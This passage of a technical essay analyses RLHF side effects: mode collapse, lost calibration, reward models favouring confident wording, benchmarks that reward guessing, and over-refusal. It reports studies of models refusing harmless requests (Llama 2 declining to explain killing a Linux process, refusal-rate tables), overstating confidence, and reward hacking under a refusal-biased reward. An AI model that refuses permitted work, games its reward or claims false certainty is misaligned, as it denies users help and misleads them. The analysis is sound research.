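where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Suppose the model prints 1 in 60% of its answers, 2 in 30%, and something invalid in the rest. The average reward is 0.9, so both numbers have an advantage of 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.06 − 0.03, which is positive, and 1 pulls further ahead of 2 although both earn the same. The drift slows as invalid answers disappear and the advantages shrink.

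Sinha and colleagues claim that collapse is inevitable, even with a KL penalty. That is too strong, because at the single optimum of the KL-regularized objective, answers with equal reward keep their original probability ratio. Their abstract also gives a different rule, in which the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward. That would leave the ratio between tied answers unchanged. Their simplest experiment doesn't depend on the theory. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions and an exactly known reward, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the current batch, the policy covered all four regions.

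The repair by GX-Chen and colleagues also changes the reward. It finds the good answer that the reference model gives most often, and raises the reward of every rarer good answer by β times the log of how many times more probable the most common one is under the reference model. With this change, many runs in the number task printed 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative questions scored by a reward model, the two versions of the repair produced an average of 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 before training and 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

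On other measures from the same test, ordinary reinforcement learning made the wording of answers more varied than before training but their meanings more alike, so whether diversity rose or fell depends on the measure. The repair didn't restore the variety of meanings.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

A rival explanation puts the cause in the ratings. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters therefore favour typical text, and that this typicality bias drives mode collapse. They model the reward as

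r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

plus noise, where α now measures the strength of the bias. Text that a pretrained model finds probable stands in for text that people find typical. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias makes the more typical of two equally good jokes more likely relative to the other, and the effect grows as β falls. Without the bias, the ratio of their probabilities would stay the same. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a joke that was twice as likely as another equally good one becomes about 100 times as likely.

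Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a pretrained model got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each ± 0.07.

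This is good evidence that raters lean toward typical text, but weaker evidence about how much collapse results. The estimate uses the average log probability per token, while the formula for the policy uses the probability of the whole answer, so the factor of 100 is only an illustration. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and a typical answer may be more helpful because it is easier to read.

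*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. When a model was asked five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one each time. The remedy is to ask instead for five jokes and their probabilities. The paper argues that the most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely set of five contains different jokes. The table gives diversity scores averaged over several commercial and open models, where 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning and higher scores mean more variety.

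| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for five answers at once produced most of the improvement, and nearly nine-tenths of it for jokes. The results show that a model can still produce varied answers after mode collapse, but they leave the cause of the collapse open, because the new prompt should help whether the bias came from the raters or the optimizer.

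### Diversity after SFT and after RLHF

If RLHF's objective narrows outputs, they should be less varied after RLHF than after SFT. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared the two. Kirk's group found that PPO made summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across prompts, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). The study found no meaningful difference for models that follow general instructions. Later work on other model families found that some lose most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO, so RLHF can't be the only cause of the loss.

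Skobelev and colleagues studied how SFT affects variety by measuring the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If p is the distribution of answers, this chance is the sum of p(y)² over all answers y. They divided the model's chance of a match by that of the people it is supposed to imitate, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little.

Four small instruction-tuned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After training on about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, every median was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 before it fell again.

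Outputs were also sometimes too varied, though less often. On programming tasks, the two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied, and SFT moved both pairs toward the human level. In an experiment with tiny models and artificial languages, models trained from scratch on the smallest samples were too varied because they had not yet learned which tokens were common. SFT on too little data can therefore leave outputs either too varied or not varied enough.

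Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching probability is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution that SFT imitates and q is the model's. More data and better training reduce that divergence and so eventually remove the gap. RLHF has no such guarantee, because even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training, it turns the 80–20 split into a million to one at β = 0.1.

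### Is variety missing from the reward?

A defender of the single-cause view can reply that mode collapse is still overoptimization, because a score for single answers is itself a proxy. Developers want answers that are good and varied, but the reward measures only whether each one is good, so optimizing for it reduces variety.

The narrow reading can't support the reply, because the majority preference takes over even when the reward model copies the raters exactly. The middle reading supports it better, since typicality bias is an error in human judgments, and less biased ratings should reduce the collapse it causes. But the middle reading can't explain why a model prints only 1 when the program rewards 1 and 2 equally, or why a policy settles in one of four equally good regions, because those rewards contain no error about any single answer. Only the wide reading covers these cases, but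 it is close to true by definition.

Some reward for single answers will always produce the desired variety. Setting r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), the formula behind DPO, makes any distribution π* optimal. The defender could therefore also argue that whenever a policy collapses, its reward was wrong because it differed from this one.

But such a reward is an odd standard of correctness. Suppose the reference model prints 1 in 80% of its valid answers and 2 in the other 20%. At β = 0.1, an even split requires a reward about 0.14 higher for 2 than for 1, although neither number is a better answer. With the same rewards and β = 0.01, the policy would print 2 nearly every time. Raters who judge one answer at a time couldn't supply these scores, because the scores depend on β and on how often the reference model already gives each answer.

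## Why are models less calibrated after RLHF?

The sharpening that turns a majority preference into a nearly unanimous one also distorts a model's confidence. If a model comes to give 99% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time, its answers become less varied and its probabilities overstate its accuracy. Researchers usually measure token probabilities by asking a multiple-choice question and comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. They measure confidence stated in words separately, by asking the model to add a line such as "Confidence: 8" or by looking for phrases such as "I think" and "I'm certain".

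A model's stated probabilities and its token probabilities can differ in calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated, even after its token probabilities were rescaled to fit the data. Results for GPT-3.5 were similar.

### Token probabilities before and after RLHF

Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and RLHF tends to make them less so. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied pretrained models, but they also found that a policy trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless appeared very miscalibrated. They largely fixed this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one, using the same temperature, T = 2.5, for every test. They warned that more intensive reinforcement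 learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

The best-known illustration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025). Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched less well.

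Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern in an open model. They took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT and trained it further with DPO. The DPO model was significantly less calibrated than the SFT model on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

### Why a correct reward makes a model overconfident

Suppose that for questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions are which. Let q be the probability it gives to A. Next-token training charges the model minus the log of the probability it gave to whatever the text says next. If the text is accurate, the average loss is

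−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. It rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99, so it penalizes overconfidence. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities get the best score on average.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. If a model gave its high-probability outputs too much weight overall, scaling all those probabilities down by one common factor would reduce the loss. Training should make such a simple correction, so little miscalibration of this kind should remain. They note that having little of this miscalibration is a weaker property than having a low ECE.

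If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which keeps rising until q = 1. Only the KL penalty keeps q below 1. The optimal policy multiplies the original odds of A by exp((0.7 − 0.3)/β), so at β = 0.1 the odds rise from 2.3 to about 127.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
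| Probability given to A | 70% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| How often A is right | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Sampled answers that are right | 58% | 61% | 67% | 70% |

At β = 0.1, the policy's confidence in A exceeds its accuracy by 29 points, even though the reward contains no error. The policy is also right more often than the reference model, because it no longer gives the less likely answer 30% of the time.

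The example suggests why a single temperature can correct so much of the miscalibration. If a calibrated reference model assigns probability p to A, optimization adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds of A. When p is not far from one half, the original log-odds are about 2(2p − 1), so optimization multiplies them by roughly 1 + 1/(2β) for any such p. Dividing by a temperature equal to that factor approximately restores them. At β = 0.1 the temperature is 6, which brings the 99% in the table back to 69%. The correction is less exact for easier questions, where an original 90% comes back as 85% and an original 99% as 92%.

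Ordinary RLHF rewards many things besides correctness, so it may distort some probabilities more than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen et al., 2024) therefore uses a separate predicted temperature for each token. It reports that this improves calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

Slocum and colleagues instead used Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own weight. With a large enough weight, the Mistral model became better calibrated than it had been after SFT, with accuracy similar to DPO's. A weight only slightly larger than in DPO improved both accuracy and calibration over DPO. Because a larger weight also reduces the reward's influence, it may improve calibration just by reducing optimization pressure.

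On the four tests, the miscalibration of token probabilities therefore looks much like mode collapse. It grows with optimization pressure, is largely absent from pretrained models and persists under a perfect reward, as in the 70–30 example. But reward errors can make it worse. If a faulty reward in that example scored B 0.4 higher than A, the policy at β = 0.1 would give B 96% probability and be right only about 32% of the time.

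Whether the loss of calibration is a failure depends on how the probabilities are used. A developer who uses them to flag doubtful answers needs them to match how often the answers are right, but a user who wants one answer is better off with the policy that nearly always says A. Kalai and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has to make errors to stay calibrated in their sense. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid those errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

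### Stated confidence under a correctness reward

Next-token training does not similarly ensure that the confidence a model expresses in words is calibrated. A pretrained model learns how often people write "I'm certain" in a given context, but those people knew different things from the model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, before and after reinforcement learning. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and another added a score for stated confidence. The table's last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

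| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE (points) | Other accuracy | Other ECE (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA did fall from 53 to 37 points, but this was because the model was right more often. After training with the correctness reward, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims complete certainty has an ECE of exactly 37 points. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose. Training on maths problems similarly lowered ECE from 39 to 26 points on maths and raised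 it from 45 to 49 elsewhere.

Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the correctness reward for its confidence only after training, so the reward can't have directly favoured high stated confidence. But it also gave the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

Their remedy is a proper scoring rule. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

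z − (c − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and that maximum is p². In the 70–30 example, answering A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while answering A with 99% confidence earns 0.41. Answering B with 30% confidence, which is also calibrated, earns only 0.09. The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

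The correctness term is necessary too. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would get a perfect score of 0, while answer A with 70% confidence would average −0.21. Damani and colleagues say earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this problem. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty can bring it back even with the correctness term, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence would still score 0.

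On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by less than a point and removed nearly all the calibration error. The training prompt also included an instruction for the model to analyse its own uncertainty, but this explains little of the improvement. With the combined reward and no such analysis, the ECE was still only 9 points. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE only from 37 to 34. The error remained large on unfamiliar datasets, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), combines the same two terms and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

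Calibration can only be measured over many answers, but a reward that scores one answer at a time can still encourage it. If each answer includes a stated confidence, the reward can be designed so that stating confidence honestly earns the highest average score. A reward that depends only on the text can't do this for token probabilities, because the same text gets the same reward however probable it was.

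Reasoning also inflates the token probabilities of a model's final answer, because the model has usually settled on that answer before writing it. Damani and colleagues also calculated confidence from these probabilities in the model trained on correctness alone. These probabilities had an ECE of 36 points, almost the same as stated confidence. But they still contained information that stated confidence had lost, since they were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

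### Reward models that prefer confident wording

A learned reward can also favour stated confidence directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for evaluating reward models. They added a confidence score to each answer, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

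*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a similar bias in how an OpenAssistant reward model scored wording. Plain statements scored 4.03, statements with emphatic phrases 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. The model gave higher scores to plain text rather than to confidence as such, but this would still discourage a policy from expressing doubt. The paper also found that models still used emphatic phrases more than hedged ones at the maximum sampling temperature, so adjusting the temperature, which works for token probabilities, doesn't fix the wording.

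To see what such a reward does to a policy, Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO. They write that PPO worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, expected calibration error (ECE) rose on five of six datasets for Mistral and fell on four of six for Llama.

As in Damani's experiment, rising accuracy can hide rising confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average stated confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on that average. The table gives this sum for Llama, calculated from Leng and colleagues' results. In the last two columns, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model also scored stated confidence. The first of these columns shows results with the unchanged reward model,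 and the second shows results with the repaired one.

| Questions | SFT | Standard PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | Same, repaired reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school maths | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Science | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Common sense | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| Misconceptions | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| Counting objects | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
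| Professional knowledge | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

By this estimate, standard PPO raised Llama's confidence on all six datasets, but by less than two points each time. The SFT model was already very overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 98% on the maths questions, although it answered only 12% of them correctly. When the original reward model scored stated confidence during training, the policy's stated confidence was near 100% on every dataset. With the same prompts and a repaired reward model, the policy's confidence fell below the SFT level on all six.

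To repair the reward model, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned it to prefer high confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. They also tried a method that leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining answer and then adjusts the score to

r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores. Confidence then adds to the reward of an above-average answer and subtracts from that of a below-average one. On the common-sense questions, Llama's ECE was 17 points after standard PPO, 12 with the repaired reward model and 5 with the adjusted score.

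This adjustment, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule. It changes linearly with c, so the policy gets the most reward by claiming 100% confidence whenever the expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. A model with 70% confidence in an answer would still get the most reward for claiming certainty. An above-average score also doesn't prove that an answer is right.

The preference for high confidence scores probably comes from the reward model rather than the raters. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so raters rarely chose between "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2". The reward model must have extrapolated from something else, perhaps from confident answers that were also better, as Casper and colleagues suggested. That error counts as proxy overoptimization under the narrow reading. The penalty for hedged phrases is harder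 to classify, because raters do see hedging and may dislike it.

A learned reward doesn't always raise stated confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose confidence stayed at its starting level until they penalized long answers.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Saying "I don't know" is the simplest way to express low confidence, but most tests give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave nothing for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a passable answer containing false claims. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a wild guess at a stranger's birthday scores higher on average than abstaining.

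"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, guessing earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. This rewards a model for knowing whether its confidence is above the target, while the Brier score rewards it for stating its exact probability of being correct.

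A correctness reward in reinforcement learning has the same flaw as these benchmarks. But benchmarks can also affect models trained with a different reward, because developers use the scores to choose between training methods and finished models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

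They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The experiment measures errors and abstentions rather than calibration. It shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from it.

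The flaw here is in how the grader scores individual answers. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which Kalai and colleagues cite, rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A grader that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer departs from what the developer wants, which fits the middle reading.

### The four tests for stated confidence

Stated confidence gives different results from token probabilities on the four tests. Stated confidence is already badly calibrated before any reward optimization, in both the pretrained Qwen model and the SFT version of Llama. Reward optimization is therefore not necessary for this miscalibration, although it can make it worse.

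The evidence on optimization pressure is weaker. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence was higher after PPO than before, but that comparison can't show how confidence changes as β falls or training continues. The effect also depends on what the reward measures. Optimizing harder against the original reward model should raise stated confidence, while doing so against Damani's combined reward should bring it closer to the model's actual accuracy.

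The failure persists if the reward checks only whether the answer is right. If the reward also scores stated confidence properly, most of the error disappears on the training questions, but about half remains on other questions. Scoring confidence is the more reasonable standard for a perfect reward here, since a false claim of certainty makes a single answer worse. In the 70–30 example, by contrast, answer A is equally good whether the policy gave it 70% or 99% probability.

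Correcting the reward also reduced overconfidence in two comparisons, without a large loss of accuracy. Leng's comparison changed the reward model but kept the prompts the same, and Damani's changed the reward but kept the questions and starting model the same. Neither held the policy's distance from the reference model fixed, as the strictest version of the test requires.

The narrow and middle readings can therefore explain much of the verbal overconfidence that RLHF adds, but they can't explain why a policy trained on a correct reward gives 99% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time. A developer who repaired the reward model could still need to adjust the temperature to correct the token probabilities, and that adjustment would not stop the model from writing "Confidence: 10" after a guess.

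## Is over-refusal learned from the reward or written into the safety data?

When asked how to kill a Linux process, Llama 2 Chat refused but gave the answer anyway. In the full reply, which Lambert reproduces, the model declines to harm a process, then advises the user to read about process management and lists some useful tools, including "kill", the command that does what the user asked. The model had no good reason to refuse and was reacting to the word "kill" in the request.

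A model can learn to over-refuse by imitating refusals during SFT, or because the reward for refusals is too high and optimization exploits the error. Safety data can contribute to both, since developers use answers to dangerous requests as SFT examples and train reward models on comparisons of such answers.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target, such as weeds, and some are set in a video game. It also contains 200 dangerous questions, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" treats both questions the same way, so it gets one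 of them wrong.

The team read every answer and counted partial refusals separately. In a partial refusal, the model typically declines and then answers anyway. The table gives the 2023 results for the harmless questions.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
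| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral 7B did well here because it refused almost no questions, even the most dangerous ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the dangerous questions. Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that models give certain words too much weight. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a game and still refused it.

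Removing Meta's system prompt halved Llama 2's refusals without further training, so the prompt caused part of the over-refusal. Meta dropped it after criticism that included an early version of *XSTest*. Lambert adds that chat products often run separate safety filters, so a refusal may not come from the chat model.

Lambert says these refusals have become less prominent, but models still refuse many harmless requests on harder tests. On *FalseReject* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5% of the harmless requests, Mistral 7B 82.1%, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 78.4%, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only 56.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1 also answered fewer than the small Llama. Greater capability evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal. Newer models don't always refuse less either. When *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models told to adopt a persona, later Llama and Qwen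 models refused less than their predecessors, but Gemma 2 models refused more.

Context that should make a request look safer can make a model more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 harmless requests that look toxic, and finds that small models can refuse more when the prompt invokes legal authority. It cites a similar result in cybersecurity, where stating that the user had authorization increased refusals. Models may treat legal language as another sign of danger, though it could also be reasonable for a model to discount a claim of authority that it can't check.

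### Refusals after SFT alone

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues produced over-refusal without any reward optimization. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 100 to 2,000 dangerous instructions with safe answers, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of *XSTest*. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that look dangerous.

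Meta ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes six models trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. False refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline requests, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The paper assigns this experiment to the RLHF stage, but it describes fine-tuning the pretrained model for two passes through the data, so the result probably concerns SFT.

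The wording of the refusals matters as well as their number. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 dangerous ones, changing only how the answers to the dangerous ones were written. The table shows how often the resulting Llama 3.1 8B models complied with harmless *XSTest* questions and with two sets of harmful requests.

| Answers to dangerous requests in training | Harmless | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
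| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't help with that", then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "I can't help with that" only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| A reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| A reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning of the answer to the end raised compliance with harmless questions from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim argue that repeating a stock sentence across many dangerous requests teaches the model to associate that sentence with the words those requests share, while an explanation, such as why counterfeiting is illegal, depends more on the subject of the request. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a related remedy. As more of the safety examples included reflection on whether the request was safe, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe.

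As with sycophancy, SFT examples written by chat models may pass on habits those models learned from an earlier reward. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers for Bianchi and colleagues, and a Llama 3.3 chat model rewrote those used by Kim and Kim. But that doesn't explain why moving one sentence made such a difference.

### How safety comparisons can distort the reward

Safety data can also cause refusals through the reward model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how this happened at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They warn that annotators given vague instructions fall back on their own biases, which can make a model overcautious. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Vague instructions can affect AI raters too. Mu and colleagues note that Constitutional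 AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles, uses guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave the model to decide what counts as harmful.

The researchers' own annotators had detailed guidelines and months of practice, yet the first policy trained with PPO on their comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had been asked to collect varied answers to each request, but they hadn't been told to include needless refusals among the bad answers, and only a third of the harmless requests had one. As a result, the comparisons contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

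Mu and colleagues then replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50, and retrained. The new policy no longer refused everything. The annotators' guidelines didn't favour needless refusals, so most of this error arose because the reward model failed to learn the intended judgments. This fits the narrow reading, although gaps in the data caused the failure.

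Near-equal scores alone don't explain why the policy refused everything, since the optimal policy preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers. A possible explanation is that the policy couldn't reliably tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose a share q of some similar-looking requests is harmful. Let H be the reward gained by refusing a harmful request instead of answering it, and S the reward gained by answering a harmless request instead of refusing it. A policy that treats all these requests alike earns more by refusing when qH > (1 − q)S, or

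q > S / (S + H)

Suppose answering a safe request earns S more reward than refusing it, and refusing a harmful request earns H more than answering it. If S and H are equal, refusing earns more on average when more than half the requests are harmful. If S is only 0.1 and H is 4, refusing earns more when more than about 2.4% are harmful. A reward model that barely penalizes needless refusals can therefore lead a policy to refuse almost anything that looks slightly risky.

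### An asymmetric reward for refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward that deliberately favoured refusal. After SFT, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The programmed reward depended on whether the request was harmless, risky or ambiguous, and on whether the answer contained a refusal phrase.

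| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This reward still penalizes refusing a harmless request, so a policy that could identify every request correctly would answer all the harmless ones. But H is 6 and S is 3, so when a policy can't tell requests apart, refusing earns more reward on average if more than a third of them are risky. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 36% were risky, so a policy that ignored the image and the question would average +0.12 by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering. The reward also deducts 0.01 per word, which lowers the threshold for refusing from 33% to about 18% if an answer takes 150 words and a refusal takes 10.

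Yao and colleagues used a larger model to judge whether each answer was reward hacking. The criteria covered generic or irrelevant answers as well as needless refusals. They compared the asymmetric reward with one that gave extra points for using words from a reference answer and no longer favoured refusing ambiguous requests.

| Model parameters | Hacking with asymmetric reward | Hacking with revised reward |
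| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

When both training and testing included ambiguous requests, the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate under the asymmetric reward rose to 48.1%, and refusals became more common. Larger models hacked less, perhaps because they were better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, but the judge still scored the 32-billion-parameter model's answers below the SFT model's in 54.9% of cases.

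These results show that optimization can produce needless refusals when the reward favours caution. They are weaker evidence of how often RLHF does so in practice, because Yao and colleagues designed the reward to cause the problem and used no human ratings.

### A trade-off between two errors

Some over-refusal may be a deliberate choice. If a developer thinks that answering a harmful request is twice as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold S/(S + H) is one third. If 40% of a group of requests are harmful and the policy can't tell which, it should then refuse them all, including the 60% that are harmless. To refuse fewer of the harmless ones, the policy would have to learn to tell the requests apart. More optimization against the same reward would not reduce these refusals, and neither would a more accurate reward model.

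Developers weigh unsafe answers against false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and compared the rates of both errors. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to be comparably safe.

Lambert mostly blames choices like these for the refusals of 2023. He says the refusals reflect an overly cautious period of development more than the potential of RLHF, and that training methods and data guidelines together set the balance developers wanted. But he also lists over-refusal as a sign of over-optimization, as he and Calandra did in their earlier paper. The two views are compatible because optimizing harder against an overly cautious reward can make a model even more cautious.

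No sensible balance of risks requires refusing to explain how to stop a Linux process. Developers could have reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, as Mu and colleagues showed with a rule-based reward. Their method uses a language model to check each answer for simple features, such as whether it refuses or criticizes the user, and adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. People familiar with OpenAI's safety rules judged the resulting models.

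| Source of reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and corrected safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

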